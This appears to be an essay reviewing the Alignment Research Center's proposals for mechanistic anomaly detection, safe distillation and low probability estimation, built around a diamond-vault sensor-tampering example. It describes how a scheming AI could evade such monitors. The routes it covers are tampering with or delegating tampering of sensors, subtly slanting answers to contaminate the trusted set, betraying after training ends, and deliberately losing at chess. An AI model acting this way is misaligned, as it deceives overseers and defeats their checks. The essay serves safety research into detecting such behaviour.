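1. Find an explanation of the behaviour on the trusted set.
2. Choose a number ε (epsilon) that is larger than the share of the behaviour that bad reasons could account for in that set.
3. Consider sub-explanations, which keep some of the mechanisms in the explanation and ignore the rest. A sub-explanation is "plausibly good" if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set.
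4. On a new input, work out how much of the behaviour each plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for, and take the smallest share.
5. Flag the input if that share is low.

Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but the developer believes that together they make up less than ε of the behaviour. If so, the good reasons together account for more than 1 − ε, so the set of all good reasons is one of the plausibly good sub-explanations. When an output depends entirely on bad reasons, this sub-explanation accounts for none of it, so the smallest share is 0 and the test flags the output. The developer doesn't have to recognise or describe tampering, but does have to be right that it was rare. The test also flags outputs that depend entirely on good reasons that happen to be rare.

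In replies to comments on the Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal, Christiano said that one way to ignore a mechanism is to replace some quantity inside the model with its average on the trusted set. The paperclip predictor always decides to answer honestly on the trusted set, so replacing that decision with a permanent yes makes no difference there. On a new input where the predictor decides to lie, the altered explanation can't account for its answer, so the test flags the input.

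### Four reasons for a safe-looking diamond

ARC's simplest setting assumes the reasons are disjoint, meaning exactly one is at work in each case. A sub-explanation then accounts for either all of a new case or none of it. The smallest share is 0 if the developer can drop the reason at work and still have a plausibly good sub-explanation, and 1 otherwise. The procedure therefore amounts to flagging any reason whose share of the trusted cases is at most ε.

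Suppose the predicted footage shows a diamond for one of four reasons, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01:

| Why the footage shows a diamond | Share of trusted cases | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.50 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The lock defeats the thief | 0.30 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A guard stops the thief | 0.19 | Pass | Pass | Flag |
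| Someone has tampered with the camera | 0.01 | Pass | Flag | Flag |

When ε is 0.02, a plausibly good sub-explanation must cover at least 98 per cent of the trusted cases. A sub-explanation that leaves out tampering still covers 99 per cent. One that leaves out the guard covers only 81 per cent, so the guard must be included and the test flags only tampering.

When ε is 0.25, a sub-explanation has to cover only 75 per cent. It can now omit the guard, or even both the guard and the tampering, because it would still cover 80 per cent without them. It can't omit the lock, because it would then cover only 70 per cent. The test still catches tampering, but it also flags every case in which a guard stopped a thief, so about 19 per cent of normal cases become false alarms.

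If the developer underestimates the tampering and sets ε at 0.005, no plausibly good sub-explanation can leave tampering out, so the test passes tampered cases. This mistake is harder to notice than setting ε too high, because a tampered case that passes looks like any other pass, while an ε of 0.25 soon produces many false alarms.

In a real network, several mechanisms usually contribute to the same output, as A and B did. The smallest share can then be anywhere between 0 and 1, so someone has to choose a cutoff. ARC was "quite optimistic" in 2022 that the same idea would extend to more general explanations, though it had not yet defined them.

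### Why a reason must be kept or dropped as a whole

In the vault example, the shares are terms in the sum 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.19 + 0.01. Dropping the guard means dropping every case in which a guard stopped a thief, which is 19 per cent of the trusted cases. This loss prevents the test from flagging a common, harmless reason.

Suppose sub-explanations could instead sort individual cases into good and bad, as a trained classifier can. One of them could then exclude only the plan that the guard carries out at ten past four next Tuesday. It would lose almost nothing on the trusted set, so it would be plausibly good, but it would not account for that plan. A sub-explanation like this could be built for any other new input, so the smallest share would always be 0 and the test would flag everything. The Alignment Research Center therefore wants the choice of sub-explanations to be like picking terms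 from a sum.

Even then, the result depends heavily on how the explanation divides the behaviour into terms. If it listed the guard's work on twenty shifts as twenty equally common mechanisms, each would have a share of 0.0095. With ε at 0.02, the test could drop any one of them, so it would flag every case in which a guard stopped a thief. If the explanation instead treated the guard and the tampering as a single mechanism with a share of 0.20, the test could not drop it and so would not flag tampering. Surprise accounting might discourage needless splitting, since twenty mechanisms take more bits to describe than one, but the division that gives an explanation its best score may not be the right one for separating good reasons from bad.

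Cumulant propagation may help here, because its estimates are already sums whose terms come from the network's weights, so nobody can redraw the terms to suit a particular input. Christiano said this example gave ARC a clearer idea of how to attribute an effect to one part of an explanation. In 2022 ARC was trying to recognise inputs that trigger a backdoor, a hidden behaviour someone has planted in a model. It was working on the special case in which covariance propagation, which tracks only averages, variances and covariances, correctly predicts how much the model's output varies.

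The number of possible sub-explanations is another difficulty. Four terms give 16 combinations, but a hundred give more than 10³⁰, so a program can't try them all and has to search. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the Alignment Research Center's proposal, suspected that this meant using a second AI to judge the first, and perhaps a third to judge the second. Christiano replied that no second AI was intended. The method has to search for an explanation and then for a sub-explanation that fails on the new input, and he expected that a program could check the results of both searches, so people would not have to trust whatever did the searching.

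Christiano's answer is more convincing when the test flags an input than when it passes one. When it flags an input, the test can produce the sub-explanation that covers the trusted set but not the new case, and anyone can check it. If the input passes, the search found no such sub-explanation, either because none exists or because the search wasn't good enough.

### How small epsilon can be

The Alignment Research Center gives an extreme example of false alarms. Suppose ε is one in a billion, and the diamond appears to stay in place for a billion equally common reasons, each a slightly different form of object permanence (the tendency of things to stay where they are). On a new input, the diamond appears safe because of object permanence type 79,927,168. That type accounts for only one billionth of the trusted cases, so the test can drop it and therefore can't distinguish it from tampering.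 The same is true of every other type, so the test would flag every normal case.

One remedy is to make ε smaller. Another is to have the AI system propose a range of plans whose reasons occur in roughly their normal proportions, and to judge the range as a whole. An explanation that left out a billionth of the reasons would then still account for almost all of the plans. ARC considers these false alarms mild and manageable, and thinks harmless but new behaviour would cause much worse ones.

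The cleaner the trusted set is, the further the developer can reduce ε. If people examined a million random examples and found nothing wrong, they could be 95 per cent confident that bad cases occur less than about three times in a million. That would not justify setting ε at one in a billion. But if ε were three in a million, any good reason rarer than that would set off the test. The calculation also assumes that people would recognise a bad case, but the test is meant for tampering that they can't recognise. The developer would need some other reason to trust the examples, such as having collected them when nobody could tamper with the cameras.

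Xu described a simpler method to Filan, in which the developer lists every mechanism that occurs in the trusted set and flags any other. People then investigate each flag and add the harmless mechanisms to the list. Xu thought that with a million trusted examples, false alarms would occur about once in a million cases, provided that new cases came from the same distribution, because any more common mechanism would already have appeared. This is roughly right for any one mechanism, but many rare mechanisms together can cause far more false alarms. With ARC's billion equally common reasons, a million examples would include at most a million of them, so at least 99.9 per cent of new normal cases would still be flagged. The method also depends on a trusted set without mistakes, because a single unnoticed case of tampering would put that kind of tampering on the list.

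Real models may be far from this extreme. The false alarm rate would depend on how many separate mechanisms produce a typical behaviour and how evenly they contribute to it. Both are hard to measure until we have explanations that identify the mechanisms.

### Whether a program could tell two mechanisms apart

The test also needs a fast way to tell which mechanism is at work on a new input. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano looks for cases where this might be impossible. His main example comes from prime numbers. To check whether a number n is prime, the Fermat test picks a random smaller number a and tests whether dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes. A few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every choice of a because of a series of coincidences among their factors. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

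There are 1,229 primes below 10,000 but only seven Carmichael numbers, so someone who assumed that every number that passed the test was prime would nearly always be right. But a powerful search for a number that passed and also had some property that is rare among primes might well find a Carmichael number, and the search for vault plans carries the same risk.

In this case there is a way to tell the two apart. If n is prime, the only smaller positive numbers whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. But 67² is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 can't be prime. The Rabin-Miller test, which is stronger than Fermat's, checks for numbers like 67 among the intermediate results of a similar calculation. But mathematicians found strong, fast tests only in the 1970s, long after they had Fermat's, and Christiano knew of no automatic way to get from Fermat's test to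 a stronger one. Similarly, a network might learn to predict what cameras will show, whether or not someone has tampered with them, without anyone having a practical way to tell which case it is predicting.

ARC hoped that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms could be told apart efficiently. Christiano knew of no counterexample, but he did not consider this strong evidence, because the claim covers every possible computation and the meaning of "distinct" is vague. He put the chance that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering at about 20 per cent. If the claim is false, mechanistic anomaly detection may not be enough by itself. Interpretability would face the same obstacle, because understanding a network better would not make it possible to distinguish two mechanisms efficiently if no efficient method exists.

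### Where the test stands in 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) devoted about a third of its research in 2022 to working out how to use explanations to detect anomalies. Ramana Kumar, another commenter on ARC's proposal, objected that the proposal could not be proved wrong. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knew" the diamond was gone while the usual explanation still applied, but the usual explanation would, by definition, not apply if the predictor "knew" this. Christiano answered that people could look for two clearly different mechanisms that no heuristic explanation separates, or try the finished method on backdoors and real cases of tampering. He agreed that several steps might fail, including defining explanations, finding them, deciding whether one applies to a given input, and keeping the number of sub-explanations small enough to avoid false alarms.

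Kumar's objection still has some force, because nobody has yet stated the proposal precisely enough to test. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one researcher's view and not the whole organisation's, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as the last of five ingredients in the Alignment Research Center's plan, and the only optional one. It says nobody has turned the idea into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone provided serious evidence for it. The researcher can't say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to understand why models perform well.

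Christiano gave a similar account in *Returning to ARC* in August 2026. He still expects explanations to help developers define loss functions, the scores that training is meant to reduce, in terms of what causes the patterns people observe. Developers could then train a model to produce footage that shows a diamond because the diamond is really there. ARC has spent little time on this recently because he thinks the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all.

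ARC currently plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model to lower that estimate. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggested estimating how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. This estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, even though the calculation does not refer to what the model is trying to do. The method would not work if the takeover were so complete that an investigation would find nothing wrong. To handle that case, developers would need to refer to the causes of what they observe, as the anomaly test was meant to do. Christiano has some ideas about how to do this but calls them "far from a complete story".

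## What should count as an unusual reason

If an explanation divides the causes of a behaviour too finely, the anomaly test flags harmless behaviour just because it is new. If it divides them too coarsely, the test may miss a betrayal, because a broad enough description fits both the betrayal and the model's usual behaviour.

### A defence as suspicious as a theft

Christiano defines the normal reason strictly. In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, so the picture never changes. The picture is normally steady because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. After the swap, it is steady because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. Christiano thinks the usual explanation would fail even for an atom-for-atom replica. An arrangement of atoms normally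 lasts because small disturbances can't shift it, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement behind. He suggests that if a robber's action did leave the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could define that action as not stealing it.

This strictness becomes a problem when an AI system has to do something new. The same proposal considers three ways for the diamond to appear safe:

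- Nobody tries to steal it.
- Someone tries to steal it, and a clever defence stops them.
- A robber steals it and tampers with the sensors.

If the trusted set contains no robbery attempts, it also contains no clever defences against them. A sub-explanation can then omit such a defence and still be plausibly good, so the test flags the defence just as it flags tampering, such as a doctored camera. Christiano worries that the test would "work too well" in this way.

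Adding some robberies to the trusted set would help only with similar robberies. A robber might send a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond when no trusted example involved nanobots. The AI system could build its own swarm and shoot down the robber's, so that the diamond drops back into place before it leaves the vault. The diamond would be safe and the cameras accurate, but the defence would rely on physics that played no part in the trusted set. It is hard to see how to define the usual reason so that it covers this case and excludes tampering.

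People who have worked at ARC agree that outlandish events would probably cause false alarms if the test relied only on a set of examples. They disagree about how outlandish an event would have to be, and on the most pessimistic view, a robber with a slightly different drill would be enough to cause a false alarm.

Vaniver, commenting on the Alignment Research Center's proposal, thought the important cases would typically involve something new. If nothing has ever cured a certain cancer, for example, nobody can check whether a new medicine cures it for the normal reason. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but could be healthy for an unusual one. Xu made the same distinction in his interview with Filan, saying he wanted the diamond to appear on camera "for the normal reason" but to be there "for any reason".

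The test would then cover only how the safe diamond produces the footage, not how a plan keeps the diamond safe. This requires finding the diamond inside the network. Xu imagined three components: a policy that chooses an action, a predictor that predicts the camera footage, and a network that checks the predicted footage for a diamond. Filan asked what would happen if the only way to save the diamond was to beat the devil at chess. An AI system that had only ever built walls would have to think about chess. The developer could leave the policy out of the comparison, so that new kinds of planning did not matter. But the predictor would still have to connect a chess game to a safe diamond for the first time, and Xu conceded that this was probably a different mechanism.

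Christiano thought the test could be useful even without a solution. An AI system limited to familiar mechanisms might still find plans too complicated for any person to follow. If unfamiliar situations were rare enough, it might also be acceptable to guard against deceptive alignment by flagging all of them for human supervision.

### Finding the diamond with two sensors

Christiano sees no way to fix the problem with only one sensor, because every event on the path to the sensor is equally part of the normal reason for its reading. His first repair adds a second sensor. Suppose the vault has a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond stays in place, both readings look right because of that shared cause, whereas a robber who doctors both sensors makes them look right through two separate interventions. Traced backwards, the histories of the two genuine readings first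 meet at the safe diamond, whether nobody tried to steal it or a clever defence saved it, while the history of a doctored reading does not pass through that point.

Xu gave Filan a numerical example. The diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, so each sensor reports a diamond half the time. If the sensors were unrelated, both would report a diamond in a quarter of cases. They both do so in about half, and the diamond's presence explains the difference.

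Now suppose that each sensor also has a random fault that makes it report a missing diamond as present one time in a thousand. If the faults are independent, both sensors are wrong together in one in a million of the cases where the diamond is missing. An explanation that assumes they are never wrong together fails to explain only about a millionth of the joint readings in the trusted set. But if someone has tampered with both sensors, the same explanation can't account for any of the joint reading.

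Triangulation uses this difference by adding a condition to the anomaly test:

1. Find the sub-explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases in which both sensors show a diamond.
2. For a new plan, keep only those that account for the camera's reading taken alone and for the plate's reading taken alone.
3. Among these, find the one that accounts for the smallest share of the two readings occurring together.
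4. Flag the plan if that share is low.

If a plan uses a new defence, a sub-explanation has to include that defence to account for the camera's reading, because without it there would be no diamond to film. The sub-explanation also has to include the link between a safe diamond and the agreement of the two sensors, because almost every joint reading in the trusted set depends on that link. The defence and the link together account for the joint reading, so the plan passes.

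If the plan is to tamper with both sensors, the sub-explanation has to include both acts of tampering, but it can leave out the fact that they occur together, which almost never mattered in the trusted set. It can therefore explain each reading separately without explaining the two together, so the test flags the plan.

Xu admitted that this sounds absurd, since anyone who knows that each sensor shows a diamond can deduce that both do. The method would work only with explanations in which such conclusions don't all follow automatically. Cumulant propagation may be suitable, because it calculates the covariance of two readings separately from their averages. A sub-explanation could keep the effect of tampering on each average and leave out its effect on the covariance.

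Another of Xu's examples shows why this would matter to a system that searches for plans. It has five levers that each cost a dollar to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes one sensor report a diamond, and the fifth does the same for the other sensor. A search for the cheapest plan that makes both sensors report a diamond would choose the last two levers, for $2, while a search that also used triangulation should choose to build the wall, for $3.

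Filan objected that a capable AI system could be the shared cause. If the system usually gets what it wants, "it wanted both sensors to show a diamond" seems to explain both readings. Xu answered that the explanation would have to describe how the system brought this about, and that the system would still have to manipulate each sensor. Xu called this part of the proposal confusing.

A good fake could be harder to detect. If it has the right appearance and weight, a single object on the plate produces both readings. The predictor might use the same internal description, such as a shiny object of a certain weight, for both the fake and the real diamond. Both readings would then trace back to that description in either case, and the fake would go undetected. More kinds of sensor might help, and Christiano expects the real world to offer far richer relationships than the two-sensor example.

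The sensors may also improve. An AI system that kept human inspectors healthy, or helped them notice small problems, would change how often their reports agreed, and Filan wondered whether the test would flag this. Xu proposed making such changes slowly. If people added a sixth camera to five existing ones, the system would ignore it at first. People could use the five old cameras to confirm that nothing was wrong, collect a new trusted set with all six, and run the test against that. If they replaced every camera at once, they would have nothing to check the new ones against.

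In 2022, Christiano thought triangulation was plausible for simple explanations like cumulant propagation, but he had mostly set it aside because the details depended on how explanations and attribution would work.

### Removing parts of a plan

ARC's other proposed repair relies on sensor tampering being fragile. Suppose an AI system protects the diamond by locking the door and posting a guard. If we remove these actions from its plan, the robber gets in and both cameras show an empty pedestal, so they still agree. Now suppose the system lets the robber in and tampers with both cameras. If we remove only the tampering with the second camera, the first still shows a diamond while the second shows an empty pedestal.

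The test would remove some actions from a proposed plan and have the predictor forecast the footage for the remaining actions. It would repeat this with different actions removed, and reject the plan if footage from different cameras was inconsistent in any forecast. An honest plan that used nanobots would pass for the same reason as the lock and the guard, however unfamiliar the nanobots were.

If the plan were in English, people could do this by crossing out sentences. But ARC has in mind plans written in a code that only the AI system understands, so nobody would know where one action ended and the next began. People could still delete pieces at random, or add noise to the model's activations, and look for contradictions. Such experiments seem promising, but they don't need heuristic explanations. ARC hopes an explanation would give a more principled way to choose what to remove, but it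 has no algorithm for doing this.

A plan with 50 actions also has about 10¹⁵ possible subsets, which is too many to try, but this may be less serious than it looks because a search wouldn't need to check them all. If the system doctored each camera with one action, removing one action at a time would expose the tampering within 50 attempts. If it doctored each camera in two independent ways, no single removal would reveal anything, but there are only 1,225 pairs to try. The search would take far more attempts if the system used many backups.

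Delegation is harder to deal with. If the AI system hires people to doctor the cameras, both cameras are doctored with the hiring and accurate without it, so no selection of the system's own actions makes the cameras contradict each other.

The test could instead remove parts of the explanation, such as the claim that the hired people will doctor the second camera. That would be much more like triangulation, because it would again separate the reason for each reading from the reason for their agreement. But the most natural explanation of the hired people's success may be that they wanted the cameras to agree and were good at their job, and it is unclear how to break that into parts. It is also unclear what would happen if the test removed a fact that honest plans depend on. For example, locks and guards work partly because gravity is constant, and without that fact the forecast might show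 a stolen diamond or a contradictory picture.

Christiano argues, in ARC's discussion of how to distinguish mechanisms, that delegation is a poor reason to abandon a method early. The hired agents still have to deliberately tamper with the sensors, so a method that handles direct tampering might extend to them. People could also watch the system's actions closely for signs that it was recruiting help. He accepts that any complete solution must eventually deal with such cases.

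The fragility test could also reject an honest plan. Suppose a robber intends to steal the diamond and doctor the cameras to hide the theft, and the AI system plans to guard the vault and both cameras. If we remove the guards from the vault and one camera, the robber takes the diamond and doctors the unguarded camera, while the other camera shows an empty pedestal. The test would reject the plan because the cameras contradict each other, although the complete plan would have kept the diamond safe and the cameras accurate. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution. Triangulation would probably avoid this false alarm, because it is applied to the complete plan, in which both cameras' readings come from the diamond.

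### A betrayal for the usual reason

The other error is to define normal reasoning too broadly. Filan pointed out that a person who learns a new board game is, in some general sense, still reasoning the same way as before. But a description general enough to cover the new game might also cover a takeover attempt by an AI system that was always waiting for the chance.

His example was a system that plans every day to behave well until day 50 and then seize power. Each day it checks the date and acts accordingly. If training ends on day 40, the system behaves well throughout training. On day 50 it follows the same plan and makes the same check, so it's unclear why the takeover should count as a new mechanism.

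Xu answered that any good explanation of the system's behaviour in training would have to mention the check. It would include the claim that the date is always before day 50, which would be false on day 50. He hoped the test would flag any quantity that was constant in training and later changed, but admitted that this rule would also flag a harmless system the first time it received a date in a new year.

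Christiano hopes for something similar with the paperclip predictor. Its decision to answer honestly never changes on the trusted set, so the test should detect when the predictor's answers start to depend on strategy.

This assumes that the predictor makes a separate decision about honesty, which it may not. A schemer, meaning a deceptively aligned system that seeks power, might score each possible answer by how much it would help the system gain power later, and give the answer with the highest score. In training, the honest answer would score highest, because people keep using a system that answers honestly. The same procedure would produce a false answer on the day of the betrayal. The system wouldn't need a strange goal like making paperclips, since power would be useful for a very wide range of goals.

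Two descriptions of this system are true in training, "it gives the answer with the highest score" and "the honest answer has the highest score", but only the first is still true during the betrayal. Christiano's test needs just one plausibly good sub-explanation that fails on the new input, so the second description would be enough. However, the method would have to find that description in a network that may have no separate category for honest answers. It would also have to avoid raising an alarm whenever a harmless regularity that happened to hold in training stops holding.

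The essay *deep deceptiveness* gives a related reason for doubt, arguing that deceptiveness is "not a simple property of thoughts". An AI system with no distinct property of deception could still deceive people, because it is a fact about the world that deceiving them would be useful. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 research account similarly places deceptive alignment in the interactions between a model's components. A method that examined neurons one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

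A more general form of the objection is that comparing a model's reasons with its reasons on the trusted set seems to assume that its motives there were good. If a deceptively aligned model behaves just like an honest one on the trusted set, its bad motives count as normal under the test. Adjusting the test to flag fewer new situations could then also make it less likely to flag a takeover, since a takeover is the old motive applied to a new situation.

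One response is to test the reasons for the measurements instead of the model's motives. In the vault example, people may be able to establish that the trusted footage shows a diamond because there was a diamond, even if they don't know why the AI system protected it. Another response is to start with a strict test that flags every abnormal reason, including a schemer's decision to turn against people, and then use triangulation to reduce the false alarms.

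Neither response fully deals with motives. Triangulation passes a plan if the sensors report the diamond's true condition in the usual way, whatever the system hopes to gain. A system that expected nobody to be able to stop it might steal the diamond without tampering with the cameras. If people choose plans by their predicted footage, they would see the theft and reject the plan. But a trained policy that chooses its own actions might foresee consequences that the separate predictor missed. When Filan pressed him on this, Xu said he didn't know how anyone could be sure that the predictor was as good as the policy.

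His example of the difficulty was a meteor heading for Earth. One AI system does something drastic to deflect it, while another sees that people will be distracted and starts a rebellion. The developer wants to allow the first response and stop the second, although neither resembles anything in training.

### When the betrayal has already begun

The schemer may have carried out small acts of subversion on the trusted set that nobody noticed, rather than behaving perfectly as assumed so far. Vikrant Varma, another commenter on the Alignment Research Center's proposal, suggested that deceptive reasoning could help cause the ordinary variation in a model's training behaviour, for example because the model had read the proposal. Christiano again proposed treating the decision to be honest as fixed, which works only if that decision was very nearly constant.

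Suppose the trusted set contains a million answers and ε is 0.001. The model answers honestly in all but 2,000 cases, in which it slants the answer too slightly for anyone to notice. A sub-explanation that assumes constant honesty accounts for 99.8 per cent of the answers, but it needs 99.9 per cent to be plausibly good. Every plausibly good sub-explanation must therefore account for at least some of the slanted answers. If the explanation treats slight slanting and open betrayal as one mechanism, that mechanism also accounts for a later betrayal, so the test does not flag it.

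If the model had slanted only 500 answers, constant honesty would account for 99.95 per cent and the test would still work. The developer could also raise ε to 0.005, which would allow for all 2,000 slanted answers, but the test would then flag harmless mechanisms responsible for up to one in 200 trusted answers. The developer doesn't know how many answers the model slanted, so has no obvious way to choose between these settings. Xu's simpler method, the list of known mechanisms, has no such margin.

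A model that understood the test would have a reason to contaminate the trusted set. It could misbehave in ways too small to attract attention, but just often enough that more serious misbehavior later would look normal.

Xu suggested to Filan that developers could start with a policy with random weights. Such a policy can't carry out a coherent plan to hack every sensor, so if a diamond appears on camera, the diamond is really there. Developers could then check whether diamonds appear on camera for the same reason under a more capable policy. Xu wasn't sure how this would work in detail.

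His suggestion is more promising for measurements than for motives. A random policy can provide clean examples of how a real diamond produces an image, but it has no motives, so any purposeful behaviour would be new compared with it. Developers would have to add examples from more capable policies, which might already be misbehaving. A varied trusted set reduces false alarms but also makes subversion easier to miss. It may be impossible to collect examples that are both varied enough and clean enough.

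### What a working algorithm would settle

Some of these disagreements are hard to state precisely without an algorithm. For example, whether a new drill would set off the alarm depends on how the method divides a network's behaviour into mechanisms, and no method yet does this for a real network. If there were a working detector, people could count its false alarms.

Researchers could also test triangulation on a small scale. The Alignment Research Center's proposal describes a simulated grid with two cameras, a diamond on a pressure plate, and rocks of various colours and weights. A robot can push things around for 200 steps before a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The robot can trap the robber, or it can put diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and get something of the right weight onto the plate. A good method should distinguish these plans. Including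 a rock with both the colour and the weight of the diamond would show whether a convincing fake defeats triangulation.

Other disputes need clearer concepts first. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's proposal, Ramana Kumar worried that a predictor might have its own concept of a diamond staying the same, which could match ours on the trusted set but still apply in a case that we would recognise as theft. Christiano thought this was probably impossible, and asked for a concrete example of what would happen in the vault and inside the predictor. Neither could settle the question without a definition of "explanation".

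The argument about schemers is also partly conceptual, because whether a betrayal happens for the usual reason depends on the level of description chosen. The argument is a strong objection to the claim that a betrayal must involve a different mechanism. It gives less reason to expect detectors to fail, because real schemers might make a separate decision about honesty that a detector could find. Researchers could train models to scheme and check whether a detector flags them, though a detector that passed this test might still miss schemers with a different internal organisation.

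A better algorithm would not by itself solve contamination, because the trusted set defines what the test treats as normal behaviour. People would also have to decide which changes to the sensors to allow. For example, Filan suggested that an AI system might give human inspectors stimulants to make them more alert. Whether that is maintenance or tampering depends partly on what the inspectors would accept.

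In 2023 Xu thought the most likely outcome was that none of this would work. If it did work, he expected it to handle new situations as well as familiar ones. ARC has often avoided the question of what counts as unusual by assuming that a slow, trusted model is available to supply the right answer.

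## Two narrower tasks: copying a trusted model and estimating rare failures

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has set itself two tasks that avoid the philosophical question of what counts as an anomaly, such as whether shooting down nanobots is a normal way to keep a diamond safe. The first, safe distillation, is to detect when a fast, untrusted model departs from what a slow, trusted model would have done, without running the slow one. The trusted model's answer is taken as right, so an anomaly is any case in which the untrusted model gives a different one. The second, low probability estimation, is to estimate how often a model does something too rare to appear in samples.

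### A fast check on a fast model

David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, describes a task called safe distillation in the essay *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. Developers have a trusted model, T, that reaches its answers through very long chains of thought. They train a smarter model, U, to solve the same problems much faster, but they worry that U is scheming and will give good answers only until it learns that training is over. The task is to build a check that takes about as long to run as U does and detects when U's answer differs from the one T would have given.

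For simplicity, Matolcsi assumes that every question has two possible answers, so that U can learn to agree with T almost always. For example, T might classify plans as safe or dangerous. U gives the same answers throughout training, but later calls a dangerous plan safe. U will also make honest mistakes. The check needn't be perfect, but it should raise few false alarms and be very likely to catch the betrayal.

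Developers could run T on a random sample of U's answers, but this works only against frequent betrayals. If they can run T on only one answer in a thousand, a single betrayal has a 99.9 per cent chance of being missed.

A fast check may exist, because U already solves the same problems as T in the time available and the check only has to be as capable as U. If U computes that a plan is dangerous before labeling it safe, its activations contain the correct verdict, and a program that reads the right activations could recover it. ARC believes it will have to solve safe distillation in order to solve mechanistic anomaly detection, so a method that fails at safe distillation is unlikely to work in the vault example.

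Matolcsi's difficulty is that T defines the right answer without helping anyone find it quickly. As far as he understood it, ARC planned to match parts of U with the parts of T that play the same role, then use those parts of U to predict T's answer. He doubts that such matching parts exist. In his example, U is a neural network that plays chess very well and T is minimax, which follows every possible line of play to the end and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. Minimax defines the right move exactly but would take far too long to run on a real game. U often chooses the same move as T, but it does so by recognising patterns rather than searching every line, so Matolcsi can't imagine which activations in U would correspond to which steps in T. Without such a correspondence, it is unclear how T would help anyone notice that U had started to lose on purpose.

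Realistic pairs of models may be no easier. U might answer in one pass through its layers while T writes out pages of reasoning. If T can also search the web or consult people, the reason that U and T agree depends partly on what the web contains and what people say, which researchers can't calculate from the weights. Matolcsi concludes that having T makes little practical difference, and that researchers would still have to detect anomalies from a set of examples. Most of ARC's theoretical work in his time there assumed a slow, reliable judge like T, so if he is right, that assumption helps less than it seems to.

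The chess example is a strong objection to matching U with T piece by piece, but a weaker one to the goal of safe distillation, because a check could succeed without that matching. A chess network that loses on purpose may still calculate which move is best, and a method that found this calculation would not need any information about minimax. But such a method would be a general way of explaining U, which is what ARC was already looking for.

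### Whether distillation makes the detector unnecessary

Distillation normally means training one model to reproduce another's outputs, usually to get a smaller or faster copy. One simple way to detect anomalies is to run the original model alongside a distilled copy and reject the original's answer whenever the two differ too much. But anyone who trusts the copy enough to do this could just use the copy's answers. That would take less compute, since only one model has to run, and it would always produce an answer, whereas the detector sometimes rejects one.

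The reason to keep both models is that the original may be more capable than the copy. If so, some of its answers will differ because they are better, and a detector that compares outputs would reject those too. Mechanistic anomaly detection would compare the reasons for the answers, so it could accept a surprising answer that the original reached in its usual way. The benefit depends on how many false alarms comparing outputs would cause and how much better the original's answers are.

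In safe distillation, developers don't trust the fast copy, U, so using it alone doesn't solve the problem. U matches the trusted model, T, wherever developers have compared the two, but a scheming U would also make sure to match T there. If distillation reliably passed on T's good intentions along with its answers, developers wouldn't need to check U.

### How far clean test runs can go

Low probability estimation replaces the trusted model with a catastrophe detector, C, which returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. Given a model M and a precise description D of the inputs it will receive, the task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for an input x drawn from D. This probability has an exact value, even if computing it is infeasible.

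The ordinary method is to run the model many times and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million runs and a rate of 3 in a million, this is about 0.05. A million clean runs therefore limit the failure rate to about 3 in a million with 95 per cent confidence, the same limit that a million clean trusted examples give. A rate just under that limit would still produce about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses, the developer would need about three billion clean runs, all on inputs typical of real use.

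When the failure rate is below the limit, runs without failures give almost no information about how low it is. In the companion essay *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi considers a developer who can do only 10,000 runs. The developer would most likely see no failures whether the true rate was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a trillion.

For many products, 3,000 small mistakes in a billion uses would be acceptable, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is concerned with actions that must never happen even once, and with failures that are rare in testing but common later. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the example of an AI engineering assistant that is safe in general but might one day propose a doomsday device. A deceptively aligned assistant would avoid proposing one in training. However good it was at recognising tests, it would presumably have some small chance of mistaking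 a test for real use, so its failure rate in testing would be slightly higher than an honest assistant's.

If the deceptive assistant makes this mistake once in a trillion tests, no realistic amount of sampling would reveal it. But a doomsday device is too complicated to design by accident, so an honest assistant's rate should be lower by many orders of magnitude. An estimate of the rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still distinguish the two assistants.

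### Estimating a failure that nobody has seen

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet. It behaves well until the check succeeds, and then does something completely different. A tester could show it newspapers with later dates, but an intelligent model might notice that the details are inconsistent. A researcher with access to the model's internals might instead find the branch that leads to the bad behaviour, even without an input that triggers it.

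The tester's job is then easier, because they can describe a huge range of possible newspapers from 2032, with the president's name and other details filled in at random, instead of writing a single convincing one. Nearly all would look fake, but a few might pass as real to the model. Hilton imagines an algorithm that finds three neurons, each checking a different detail, and determines from the weights that the bad behaviour follows if all three are active. The algorithm could then estimate how often all three are active without producing a newspaper that passes every check.

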